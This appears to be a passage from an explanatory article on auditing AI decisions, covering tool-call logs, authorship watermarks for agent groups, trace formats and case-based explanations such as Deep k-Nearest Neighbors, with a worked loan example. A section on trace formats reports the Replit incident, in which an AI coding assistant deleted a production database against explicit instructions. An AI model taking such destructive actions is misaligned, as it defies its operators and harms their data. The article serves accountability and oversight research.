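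Checking and recording each tool call seems to add little delay. In a test of their own software, which does both and signs and hash-chains the records, Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

### Recovering authorship without logs

Sometimes an auditor has only the final text, for example when someone has copied the answer of a group of agents into a report without recording which agent wrote which part. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to put that information into the text itself.

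Each agent receives a secret key that slightly shifts the scores of the tokens it chooses among, leaving a statistical pattern in its writing. An auditor with all the keys moves a window along the text and calculates how well the tokens inside it fit each agent's pattern. The auditor marks a boundary where the relative fit of the patterns changes, then assigns each stretch of text to the agent whose pattern fits it best.

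Nian and colleagues tested whether hidden patterns help identify the agent responsible when a group of agents fails. They took transcripts labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, removed the agents' names, and applied three existing procedures for assigning blame. The procedures identified the right agent in 21.51 to 24.45 per cent of cases with the hidden patterns, compared with 0 to 4.17 per cent without them. *Auditable Agents* presents this as evidence that some accountability can remain when logs are missing.

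The gap is less dramatic than it looks, since a procedure can hardly name the right agent from a transcript that contains no names. A better comparison is the same marked transcripts with the names left in, for which the procedures were right in 33 to 54 per cent of cases. The patterns thus recovered roughly half of what the names would have provided. The procedures still had difficulty finding the decisive step and were right in at most 14.71 per cent of cases.

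Identifying which agent wrote a piece of text is much easier than identifying which agent was to blame. In a separate test with four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone were right for less than 33 per cent. But an existing watermarking method, which also marks text as a model generates it, reached up to 84.2 per cent, so most of the benefit seems to come from marking the text at all rather than from the way this method does it.

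The method works only if the agents had their keys when they wrote the text. Heavy rewriting degrades the pattern, and the researchers did not test the method against people who try to remove or forge the pattern. The method also cannot recover a tool's reply or a manager's approval that never appeared in the text.

### What current trace formats preserve

Most agent software produces a trace, a structured list of the steps in a run. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, asked how much of a decision an investigator could rebuild from traces. He ran one program on sample traces in six formats: Amazon's Bedrock Agents, LangSmith, Anthropic's tool-use messages, OpenAI's Agents software, OpenTelemetry as used with Google's Vertex, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools.

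The program looked for seven properties of the decision and classed each as full, partial, missing, or hidden. A hidden property is one where the information exists but outsiders cannot inspect it.

Solozobov added a real case for comparison. In July 2025, the AI coding assistant of the software platform Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Working mainly from the incident's entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, he reconstructed four fragments of the event: the user's request, the model's response, the command to delete the database, and the deletion.

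| Property | Six trace formats | Replit, from public records |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 5 full, 1 partial | partial |
| Policy the decision relied on | 3 full, 3 missing | missing |
| Identity of the operator | 5 full, 1 missing | full |
| Scope of the agent's authority | 5 full, 1 missing | missing |
| Model's reasoning | 6 hidden | hidden |
| Action taken | 6 full | full |
| State of affairs afterwards | 3 full, 1 partial, 2 missing | partial |

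The action could be fully recovered from every format, but the model's reasoning could not be fully recovered from any. The policy was recoverable from half of the formats. One step in the Bedrock sample records the policy in force, "refund-policy-v3", while the Anthropic sample has no such step. In the Replit case, an investigator working from public records could establish what the assistant had done but not what authority it had to do it.

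This pilot is too small to support a ranking of the vendors. It uses one example of each format, which the makers of Solozobov's program wrote by hand to show that the program could read it. A real deployment might record more or less. Solozobov classified the results alone, using his own scheme. The Replit column describes what the public can reconstruct, and the company's internal logs may well have held more. The pilot does show that a system can produce an orderly trace that lacks a field an auditor needs.

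### What happened and why

If Replit's logs were complete and signed, they might show that the instruction forbidding changes was in the model's prompt, that the model issued the deletion command anyway, and that nobody approved it. This would establish what happened, but not why the instruction failed to stop the model. A stored reasoning trace might not explain that either, because such text can be plausible without being faithful. Pang and colleagues similarly say that a reconstructed decision supports later analysis of correctness, fairness and causes, each of which needs its own evidence.

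## Finding similar cases in the stored past

A complete record may show that version 1 refused the applicant with a score of −0.5, but this may not help her judge whether the refusal was sensible. To help her, an auditor can search the case store for similar borrowers and see how their loans turned out. The search involves several choices, so two auditors can get different "most similar" cases from the same store.

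### Which cases to store

Most methods search the model's training data. Poché and colleagues prefer real examples to generated ones because a real example is plausible by definition and doesn't require a second model to produce it. But if the stored data contains few cases like the applicant's, even the nearest may be too different to be of much use to her.

Each stored case also needs a label, which could be either what happened afterwards or what the model would decide. Poché and colleagues warn that a similar case meant to support the model's output confuses people if the model predicts something different for it. In the loan example the two labels happen to agree. Version 1 would refuse A, B and E (scores −0.4, −0.8 and −1.3), who defaulted, and approve C and D (scores 0.2 and 0.4), who repaid. A real store will include some borrowers who defaulted but whom the model would approve. Such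 a case is useful for criticising the model, but it's a poor illustration of why the model approved someone similar.

### Which representation to compare

Comparing hidden-layer activations instead of raw inputs finds stored cases that the model represents similarly, but the result depends on the layer. In an image network, early layers tend to respond to shapes and colours and later ones to whole objects, so a picture's nearest neighbours can change from layer to layer.

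Another option is to keep the raw inputs and weight each feature by its importance to the model. Keane and Kenny describe four weighting schemes that Shin's group in South Korea tested from 1999. One of these, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero in every training case, measures how far each prediction moves, and averages the changes. Applied to version 1 and the five stored loans, it gives income a weight of 3.04 and debt a weight of 3.92. (The formula treats the two equally, but the stored debt figures are larger.) Multiplying each difference by its weight puts Case E at a distance of 1.99 from the applicant and Case C at 2.37, so her three nearest cases are A, B and E, who all defaulted. Without the weights, the third is C, who repaid.

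These weights are global, or the same for every applicant. Local weights vary by applicant, which makes sense if debt matters more to the model at low incomes than at high ones. Local weights did much better in the Korean tests, but the group's local technique involved training a system specifically to produce weights, so it could not explain a network that already existed.

### Twin systems and feature contributions

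*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) describes twin systems, which pair a network with a case-based explainer. These systems retrieve cases by comparing *feature contributions*. A feature's contribution is its activation (the number a neuron produces) multiplied by the weight that connects it to the predicted class. Most searches of hidden layers compare only the activations.

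To illustrate the difference, suppose another lender uses a network whose last hidden layer has two neurons, with weights of 0.1 and 2 towards refusal. The lender refuses an applicant whose data produces activations of 5 and 1, and the store holds two past cases, F and G.

| | Activations | Contributions to refusal | Distance by activation | Distance by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 5, 1 | 0.5, 2 | | |
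| Case F | 5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Case G | 1, 1 | 0.1, 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

A search by activation returns case F, which matches the applicant on a neuron that hardly affects the output. A search by contribution returns case G, which matches her on the neuron that contributes most of her score towards refusal.

Keane and colleagues report that contributions tend to retrieve cases that the network puts in the same class for similar reasons, and that the method outperformed the older weighting schemes. But this doesn't always happen. Version 1 has weights of 1 and −1, so its contributions are the raw inputs with the sign of debt reversed. This doesn't change the distances, so Case C, which version 1 would approve, is still among the applicant's three nearest cases.

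They also argue that the case-based module's predictions are closer to the network's when the module uses contributions, and that this is credible evidence that it has captured the network's decision process. I would put less weight on this than they do.

Two systems can reach the same answers for different reasons. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a network that chose bids in an electricity market with a model that explicitly weighs past cases. The two chose the same bid for 95.9 per cent of inputs, but for one of the three bidding strategies, the network's scores and the support from past cases correlated at only 0.112.

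Keane and Kenny list several conditions for a neighbour to explain a decision. The network must be reasonably accurate, the extracted weights must reflect what it computes, the neighbour's relation to the new case must not be too complicated, and the user must know enough to see the connection. An applicant who has never seen another loan file may not know enough, even if the other conditions hold.

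### Which similarity measure to use

Euclidean distance depends on the units. If the auditor measured income in pounds instead of units of £10,000, the applicant's income would differ from Case C's by 1,000, from A's by 2,000 and from B's by 4,000, while the debt differences would stay below 1. Her nearest case would then be C, who repaid, instead of A, who defaulted. The auditor therefore has to put the features on comparable scales and record the scales used.

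Cosine similarity, a common alternative, compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. Someone with an income of £60,000 and a debt ratio of 80 per cent is at (6.0, 8.0), double the applicant on both features. Cosine similarity treats the two as identical, although version 1 gives one −1.5 and the other −0.5. It happens to rank the five stored loans in the same order as Euclidean distance.

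Comparing a new input with every one of millions of stored cases is slow. Locality-sensitive hashing speeds up the search by usually giving similar items the same short code, so the computer compares the new input only with cases that share its code. It can miss a similar case whose code differs. The hash functions that protect a decision record have the opposite purpose, which is to make any change to the data show.

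### How many neighbours to use

The applicant's nearest neighbour defaulted, so the evidence looks unanimous if only that case is used. Two of the nearest three defaulted, and three of all five did. Using more neighbours makes the count depend less on any one borrower but includes people who are less like her.

A method may use far more neighbours in its calculations than anyone could read. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied how to pick 1, 5, 10 or 25 training documents to show a person. They started from rankings of the documents by estimated influence on the model's output rather than by similarity. They then scored each selection by how well the selected documents' gradients could together reconstruct the gradient of the output.

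Common strategies for choosing documents, such as taking those ranked most influential, often scored worse than picking at random. The top of the ranking tends to contain outliers that influence many different outputs, as well as documents that repeat one another. Choosing influential documents that were also representative of the top 100 worked better. Schoenegger and Roth used small models, with about half a billion to a billion parameters, and did not test whether people found the selections useful. Still, repetition is probably a problem for similar cases too, since an applicant learns little more from three almost identical loans than from one.

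### Whether to show the opposite outcome

Case A supports the refusal, because its borrower resembled the applicant and defaulted. The nearest case with the opposite outcome, known as the *nearest unlike neighbour*, is Case C, at a distance of 0.608. Its borrower earned £31,000, had a debt ratio of 34 per cent and repaid. By comparing A and C, the applicant can see that the two borrowers had nearly the same income and that the one who defaulted owed more.

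Lawyers in common-law systems similarly cite both precedents with the same outcome and precedents that resemble the present case but ended differently, according to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025). The paper argues that an explanation should ideally address why one outcome occurred instead of another, which a list of supporting cases cannot do. Showing both kinds of case also makes it harder for a lender to pick only those that support its decision.

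A third kind of example, the semi-factual, describes a difference that would not have changed the outcome. Keane and colleagues imagine a farmer whose model predicts a yield of 23 tons of grass. He might learn that doubling his fertiliser would not change the yield, which could save him from wasting fertiliser and polluting the land.

Stored cases do not always make good semi-factuals. Poché and colleagues define a semi-factual as the farthest case for which the model makes the same prediction, which for our applicant is Case E. But E earned less than she did and owed more, so it is unsurprising that version 1 also refuses E. Keane and colleagues say that a good semi-factual is just short of the point where the output changes. With an income of £34,000, for example, she would still have been refused, with a score of −0.1. No stored case has those figures, so a search would not find this example.

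The store may also lack a good counterfactual. Keane and colleagues describe a method by Keane and Smyth that looks for pairs of stored cases that have opposite outcomes and differ on at most two features. It takes the pair nearest to the new case and copies the differing values into the new case. The resulting case is invented, but each copied value comes from a real one.

### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

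In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) used the search for neighbours to measure how well the training data supports a prediction. Caruana and colleagues (1999) had compared cases at a single hidden layer, but Papernot and McDaniel searched every layer and checked whether the neighbours' labels agreed with the prediction. Many later methods that judge a prediction by its neighbours' labels build on this algorithm.

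It needs a trained network, the labelled training data, a number of neighbours k, and a *calibration set* of labelled cases that played no part in training. It works as follows:

1. Run every training case through the network and store its representation at each layer.
2. Run the new input through the network. At each layer, find the k training cases with the most similar representations and note their labels.
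3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, across all layers, that have a different label. This count of dissenters is the label's *nonconformity*.
4. Do the same for every calibration case, using its true label.
5. For each possible label, calculate the share of calibration cases that have at least as many dissenters as the new input has under that label. This share is the label's p-value.
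6. Predict the label with the largest p-value.

In symbols, for an input x and a label j,

α(x, j) = number of neighbours, summed over all layers, whose label is not j

pⱼ(x) = (number of calibration cases with a count of at least α(x, j)) ÷ (number of calibration cases)

The algorithm also returns two measures of certainty. *Credibility* is the largest p-value, and *confidence* is 1 minus the second largest.

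The algorithm is designed to make the prediction itself, replacing the network's final output. On three image collections, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's. An auditor who uses it to examine an old decision must still check that its prediction matches the network's.

### The method applied to the loan refusal

Version 1 has no hidden layers, so its only representation is the raw input, and there is only one set of neighbours to find. The example uses Euclidean distance and k = 3. These are the five stored cases, from nearest to farthest:

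| Case | Distance from applicant | What happened | Among the nearest three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.224 | defaulted | yes |
| B | 0.412 | defaulted | yes |
| C | 0.608 | repaid | yes |
| E | 0.632 | defaulted | no |
| D | 0.900 | repaid | no |

If we label the applicant "default", one neighbour, C, has a different outcome. If we label her "repay", two do, A and B. We can check whether these counts are unusual by comparing them with counts for other loans. Suppose the lender has set aside ten other loans for calibration and, for each one, counted the neighbours whose outcome differs from its true outcome. The counts are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3.

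Five of the ten counts are 1 or more, so the p-value for default is 0.5. Two are 2 or more, so the p-value for repayment is 0.2. The method therefore predicts default, which agrees with version 1's refusal. The prediction has a credibility of 0.5 and a confidence of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

A credibility of 0.5 means that half the calibration loans had at least as much disagreement around their true outcome as her loan has around the label "default". By that standard, the label fits her case about as well as true labels usually fit, but this does not mean that she had an even chance of defaulting.

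The confidence of 0.8 is one minus the p-value for the other label, "repay". Only a fifth of the calibration loans had as much disagreement around their true outcome as she would have if she were labelled a repayer, so "repay" fits her less well. Papernot and McDaniel describe this second-largest p-value as the probability that some label other than the prediction is true. That is too strong, because a p-value measures how unusual a case would look under a label, not how likely the label is. A confidence of 0.8 therefore does not mean an 80 per cent chance that she would have defaulted.

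The small example also shows a weakness of counting labels. An applicant with an income of £200,000 and a debt ratio of 1 per cent would be nothing like anyone in the store, but he would still have three nearest cases, D, C and A, at distances of about 17. Two repaid and one defaulted, so the method would predict repayment with a credibility of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.8, the same figures as for our applicant. Credibility can't fall below 0.5 here, because with three neighbours and two possible outcomes, at least two neighbours always share an outcome.

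With many layers and labels, there are more chances for an unfamiliar input's neighbours to conflict. Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and 750 or 850 calibration cases. When they gave pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, credibility averaged 6 per cent, while the network's own top probability averaged 33 per cent. When they gave pictures of animals and objects to a network trained on photographs of house numbers, the averages were 15 and 52 per cent. Some test images also got high credibility for a label other than their official one, and several of these were plainly mislabelled, such as a 4 recorded as a 9.

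Papernot and McDaniel's best-known example of explanation involves a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used image network classified as "basketball". The ten training images in that class that were nearest to it in the network's last hidden layer showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air. Earlier researchers had used the photograph to show a bias related to skin colour, and the neighbours suggested that the ball might matter too. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players. The cropping is better evidence than the neighbours that the ball mattered, because it showed that changing the input changed the prediction.

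### What has extended the method since

Recent successors still judge a label by its neighbours but find and score those neighbours differently. *DANCE* (Feng, Reich and colleagues, 2026) replaces cosine similarity with a measure learned for the task, which gives more weight to the parts of a representation that matter most for predicting the labels. It returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent of the time. A smaller set, such as "cat" rather than "cat, fox or dog", is more informative.

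A label has to pass two tests to enter the set. The first limits how far down the list of neighbours the label can first appear. For our applicant, "default" appears at the first neighbour and "repay" at the third, so a cut-off of two would leave only "default". The second measures how close the label's cases are to the input's nearest neighbour, compared with the rest of the neighbourhood. Neither test measures how far the input itself is from that nearest neighbour, so the applicant with £200,000 could still look well supported.

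Across 11 image collections, with a 5 per cent error rate and one of the two image models tested, DANCE's sets averaged 4.96 labels. A one-layer version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors averaged 7.50, though its coverage was slightly more even across classes. At a 10 per cent error rate, a method that used no neighbours produced smaller sets than DANCE, averaging 2.21 labels against 2.49. The version of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors tested used the newly learned similarity measure and only one layer, so little can be inferred from it about the original algorithm. A similarity measure fitted afterwards also poses a problem for auditors because it is a second model, and two cases may be close under it for reasons that the audited model never used.

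Yan and colleagues drop the fixed number of neighbours and give every training case a share in the decision. They take the network's representations and fit a linear formula that predicts how well each possible action would have turned out. The preference for one action over another can then be written exactly as a sum over the training cases:

preference for refusing over approving = Σ αᵢ × (result of refusing − result of approving, in case i)

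Here αᵢ is the weight of case i, which depends on the representations of that case, the new input and all the other cases. Suppose refusing is better by 1 for a borrower who defaulted and worse by 1 for one who repaid. If we fit the formula to income, debt and a constant, the weights for our applicant are 0.234 for A, 0.202 for B, 0.094 for C, 0.204 for D and 0.266 for E. The three defaulters contribute 0.702 in favour of refusal and the two repayers 0.298 against it, so the net preference for refusal is 0.404. E has the largest weight even though three other cases are nearer to the applicant, so a case can contribute a lot without closely resembling her.

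These weights are all positive, which Yan and colleagues require before anyone interprets them as the relevance of past cases. With a negative weight, a borrower's default would count in favour of approving the applicant. In their bidding experiment, all 250 inputs they examined had some negative weights, so none met this requirement. The sum also describes the fitted formula, not the network itself. Yan and colleagues prove that the formula and the network must choose the same action if the formula's highest-scoring action leads the next by more than twice the largest gap between the formula's scores and the network's. In credit-card default data, 79.9 per cent of inputs met this condition.

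*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) deals with neighbours that are too different from the case in question. Its method is based on how estate agents value a house, by adjusting the price of a similar one for each difference. The method moves from the stored case to the new one in small steps, changing only a few features at a time and following how the model's output changes. In the paper's tests on estimating values, this tracked the model more closely than unadjusted cases or straight-line adjustments did, and users' estimates were more accurate.

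The same approach links Case C to our applicant. Version 1 gives C a score of 0.2. Lowering C's income from £31,000 to £30,000 reduces the score to 0.1, which is still an approval. Then raising the debt ratio from 34 to 40 per cent reduces it to −0.5, which is a refusal.

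## Testing whether the similar cases explain the decision

Version 1 would have refused the applicant even if the lender had deleted the case A loan from its store the day before, so case A was not a reason for the refusal, although it looks like one.

Similar cases can still be informative about a model if the similarity measure reflects how the model treats its inputs. Researchers can test whether it does, at least roughly.

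### Three minimal tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put together three tests that a similarity measure should pass before anyone uses it to explain a model:

1. Model randomization: rank all the training cases by their similarity to a new input, first using the trained model and then using a copy with random parameters. The two rankings should be almost unrelated.
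2. Identical class: the most similar training case should have the label that the model predicted for the new input.
3. Identical subclass: merge the original classes at random into two broad ones and train the model to tell only those two apart. If the new input is a cat, the most similar training case should still be a cat, and not just something else from the same broad class.

The randomization test is a minimal check of faithfulness. Adebayo and colleagues devised it for methods that highlight parts of an image. The other two tests check plausibility, since people would not accept "this is a cat because a similar picture was a dog" as an explanation.

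Euclidean distance on the raw inputs doesn't use the model, so it fails the randomization test. It still passes the class test for this applicant, because Case A defaulted and version 1 refused her. A measure that doesn't use the model can therefore produce a convincing neighbour.

Hanawa and colleagues tried 14 measures on six collections of images, text and tables, using both logistic regression and neural networks. These are some of their results. The last two columns give the average share of test inputs that passed.

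| Similarity measure | Randomization | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Dot product of gradients | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of gradients | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

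For comparison, *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses both class tests, gives the score for random choice as 1 divided by the number of classes. With ten equally common classes, that is 0.1.

Measures that joined all the hidden layers into one list failed the randomization test because the trained and random models sometimes ranked the training cases in much the same order. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors also uses every layer, but it searches each one separately, so this result doesn't directly apply to it.

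Influence functions estimate how much the model's error on an input would change if a training case had been left out. They did badly on the class tests because they multiply gradients together without correcting for size, so they kept selecting the same few training cases with extremely large gradients, whatever their class. A plain dot product of the loan inputs has the same problem. The applicant at (3.0, 4.0) and Case A at (3.2, 4.1) have a dot product of 9.6 + 16.4 = 26. A borrower with an income of £300,000 and a debt ratio of 10 per cent, at (30, 1), would score 90 + 4 = 94, higher than Case A, despite being very different from the applicant.

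This makes influence functions a poor way to find *similar* cases, but it doesn't show that their estimates of influence are wrong.

### Why the cosine of gradients scores so well

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients, the only measure that did well on all three tests. But some of its near-perfect class score comes from the way it works. A case's gradient depends on the model's error on that case, and the error depends on the case's label. For logistic regression, which turns a score like version 1's into a probability, they show that

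gradient cosine = (cosine of the two errors) × (cosine of the two inputs)

With only two classes, the first factor is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they differ. The loan inputs are all positive, so the second factor is always positive. Every stored loan with the applicant's predicted outcome therefore ranks above every loan with the other outcome.

If version 1 is a logistic model that predicts repayment, the gradient cosines are 0.9998 for A, 0.998 for B, 0.993 for E, −0.992 for D and −0.995 for C. (This counts the constant 0.5 as a weight on a third input that always equals 1.) Case C ranks last even though it is the nearest loan that was repaid. Version 2 gives the same five numbers, as would any other logistic formula that led to her refusal, because the weights affect the result only through the predicted outcome. On this small model, gradient cosine, the measure with the best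 scores, doesn't distinguish version 1 from version 2.

A deep network's gradients depend on its parameters in more complicated ways. Hanawa and colleagues found that the error term alone did about as well as chance on the subclass test, so the rest of the gradient must contribute something. The class score of 0.996 is still weak evidence, because a program that picked a training case at random from the predicted class would score 1.0 without showing why the model chose that class.

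### How much the randomization test can settle

Passing the randomization test shows only that a measure depends in some way on the model's parameters. For methods that score each feature's contribution to an output, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls randomization checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand.

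*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that failing the test isn't conclusive either, because a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the parameters. For example, one feature-scoring method failed when researchers discarded the plus and minus signs of its scores but passed when they kept them.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied four attribution methods to randomly initialised, untrained networks. Three of them, including influence functions, still did better than chance, for instance at finding training examples with deliberately wrong labels. The fourth was close to random. The data and the network's structure seem to provide some information about which examples belong together, even before training. A ranking that barely changes under randomisation may therefore be useful for some purposes,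 but it's poor evidence of what the model learned.

An auditor can get stronger evidence by changing whatever the similar cases have in common and rerunning the model, as Papernot and McDaniel did when they cropped the ball out of the photograph. Cases A, B and E all have debt ratios of around 40 per cent, and lowering the applicant's ratio to 34 per cent would reverse the refusal.

### Attacks on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

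Papernot and McDaniel hoped that Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would give manipulated inputs low credibility, because their neighbours should have conflicting labels. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, tested this by making small changes to pictures of handwritten digits so that their neighbours would come from the wrong class.

The method was right 98.83 per cent of the time on the original pictures. A type of attack that Papernot and McDaniel had tried themselves reduced its accuracy only to 88.91 per cent. Sitawarin and Wagner's stronger attack, with the same limit on how much any pixel could change, reduced it to 17.44 per cent. Much of the method's earlier resistance was therefore due to the weakness of the attack.

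Credibility fell from an average of 0.66 on the original pictures to between 0.05 and 0.38 under the different versions of the stronger attack. But Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that the scores can't be used to detect the altered pictures without significantly reducing accuracy on ordinary ones. A cut-off strict enough to reject most altered pictures would also reject many unusual but genuine pictures.

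An auditor can reasonably look more closely at a decision with low credibility, but high credibility doesn't show that the decision is right. If someone has manipulated the input, the neighbours will appear to support the wrong answer, and showing them to the person affected would make the error more convincing. The attacks assumed full knowledge of the network and its training data, which a lender would have but a loan applicant wouldn't. Sitawarin and Wagner also tested only digits, and a few of their altered pictures might look like a different digit to a person too.

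### Choosing a handful of examples

Even with a good ranking, the top few cases may make a poor set, because outliers and near-duplicates tend to crowd the top.

Schoenegger and Roth report scores for language models that show how poor such a set can be. The scores, in decibels, measure how well a weighted mix of the documents' gradients reconstructs the output's gradient. A score of 0 is no better than using no documents, and every 10 decibels below 0 multiplies the squared error by ten.

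They ranked documents with DataInf, a fast approximation to influence functions. The ten most influential documents scored −22.87, meaning the squared error was about 190 times as large as with no documents. Ten random documents scored −2.57. Choosing documents that also represented the rest of the top hundred raised the score by about 3 points, which was still far worse than choosing documents at random.

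The scoring rule may account for some of this. The weights in the mix can't be negative and must add to 1, so documents with very large gradients tend to overshoot, while documents with tiny gradients land near 0. That might be why the ten *least* influential documents scored −0.14, better than a random set. Schoenegger and Roth's explanation is instead that removing those documents would disturb the model's original prediction least.

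Simple word matching did much better. The ten documents that shared the most words with the test example scored 22.24, and a version that also selected for coverage scored 30.00. But ranking documents by shared words doesn't involve the model, so it would fail the randomization test.

As a check, Schoenegger and Roth trained the model for one more step on each set and measured whether this made its original output more likely than a step on random documents did. The score was barely correlated with this effect across all the sets (0.09), but the correlation was 0.58 among sets that scored above 0. They consider this kind of relevance necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

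### Whether people catch more errors

Similar cases might help people notice when a model is wrong, even if the cases played no part in its computation. They might also just make people trust the model more. To tell these effects apart, a study has to include wrong predictions and measure how often people reject them.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, asked 60 people to judge a classifier's identifications of bird species. Each person saw 30 photographs from a pool in which half the identifications were wrong. For each photograph, 33 people saw five similar pictures of the predicted species, and the other 27 saw one picture of each of the five species the classifier ranked as most probable.

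People who saw five species rejected 49.31 per cent of the wrong identifications, compared with 22.28 per cent for people who saw only the predicted species. They also accepted fewer of the correct identifications, 79.78 per cent instead of 90.99 per cent. The increase in rejections was larger for wrong identifications than for correct ones, so they were better at telling good predictions from bad ones, and their overall accuracy was 64.58 per cent compared with 54.55 per cent.

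A measure passes the identical class test by retrieving a case from the predicted class. This is a weakness of the test, because people who saw only such cases accepted more than three-quarters of the classifier's errors.

The benefit of showing five species also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. It was right on 88.59 per cent of its full test set. At that accuracy, if people behaved as they did in the study, they would judge about 83 per cent of identifications correctly when shown only the predicted species, and about 76 per cent when shown five. Showing five would then be worthwhile only if missing an error were much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

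Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, still showed people examples from the predicted class but selected them differently. Their method constructs a typical image of each class, finds the regions that matter most for recognising the class, and selects three training images that are close to the typical one in those regions. They compared this method with nearest neighbours from a twin system, using numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. The 98 participants, all native English speakers, each judged 36 predictions, half of which were wrong.

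People who saw the typical examples rated the wrong predictions at 2.49 on a five-point scale of correctness, compared with 2.83 for people who saw the nearest neighbours. Ratings of correct predictions were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35. The share of accurate judgements was 0.70 with typical examples and 0.65 with nearest neighbours, and people who saw typical examples answered about three seconds faster. Neither trust nor satisfaction differed significantly, so the typical examples modestly improved error detection rather than just raising trust. Everyone in the study saw examples of some kind, so it didn't test whether examples are better than none.

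The typical images were farther from the input than the ordinary neighbours, and the formula that ranks them compares each candidate with the typical image instead of the input. The typical images show what the predicted numeral usually looks like, so people can see that the input doesn't match, but they are less informative about why the network made its mistake.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared examples with unaided judgement. Their 26 participants either guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a biography. Each judged 16 cases alone, then judged them again with an AI's predictions, six of which were wrong. The predictions came with LIME's feature scores for half the cases and with the two nearest training examples for the other half.

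Feature scores made people follow the AI's wrong predictions more often and didn't improve their decisions. The examples reduced this overreliance, and people who used them did better than people alone or the AI alone. Copying the examples' true labels would have given only 63 per cent accuracy on income and 60 per cent on professions, so participants must have done more than copy. Some compared the examples with the case they were deciding and judged whether they were alike.

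That study chose neighbours by the distance between inputs. This method would fail the randomization test, but the neighbours still helped people catch errors. The sample was small, though, and most participants had a graduate degree and experience with machine learning. Chen and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which examples did worse than feature scores at helping people decide when to rely on an AI.

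Examples can also change how people judge the case itself. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked people to predict whether an image classifier would label a picture correctly. People predicted more accurately when they saw the picture's nearest neighbours in the network's representation, but there were signs that the neighbours also influenced how they classified the picture themselves. Similarly, someone reviewing a loan refusal could get better at predicting the model's decisions but become less able to judge independently whether to disagree with them.

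Studies like these are slow and expensive, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could stand in for the participants. They gave 14 models a version of Chen and colleagues' income task and compared how people and models ranked three conditions: no AI advice, advice with feature scores, and advice with nearest neighbours. The average rank correlation was 0.67, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.44 to 0.80. For six of the 14 models, the interval wasn't entirely above zero. Kenny and colleagues recommend using such simulations to supplement tests with people, not to replace them.

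## Systems that decide by consulting their own past

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a program that finds the three past borrowers nearest to an applicant, by the same Euclidean distance as before, and refuses her if most of them defaulted. For our applicant these are cases A, B and C, two of whom defaulted, so the program refuses her. Naming the three cases is now a faithful explanation, since anyone with the stored cases and the distance rule can repeat the whole calculation.

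Two other designs use stored cases to make decisions. Prototype networks compare an input with typical parts of past examples, and some agents that learn by trial and error store their past attempts. How much the cases explain a decision depends on what else the system does with them.

### Nearest neighbours and retrieval

The loan program is a nearest-neighbour predictor, and it is unusually easy to follow because it measures distance using two quantities that the applicant understands. A program that compares photographs or documents usually measures distance between representations computed by a neural network. People can still follow the vote among the nearest cases, but they can't see why the program counted those cases as nearest.

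A retrieval-based predictor is harder to interpret. It searches a store for relevant items, and a network then computes the output from the input and those items. One example is a language model that searches a company's files before answering. The list of files shows what the search returned, but the network may not have used all of them and may have relied instead on what it learned in training. An auditor can test whether a file was necessary by removing it and running the network again. If the answer stays the same, the file wasn't necessary, although another one may have supplied the same information.

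### How a prototype network decides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, an image classifier that stores small parts of training images as *prototypes*. Trained on 200 species of birds, it has ten prototypes for each. Rudin and colleagues give an example of its explanations: a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of prototypical clay-coloured sparrows. The network classifies a picture as follows:

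1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of 7 × 7 representations, one for each region.
2. For each prototype, the network measures the distance to every region and converts it into a similarity score.
3. It keeps only the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies each of these scores by the prototype's weight for a species and adds up the results. The species with the highest total wins.

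If d is the distance between a prototype and a region, the score is

similarity = log[(d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)]

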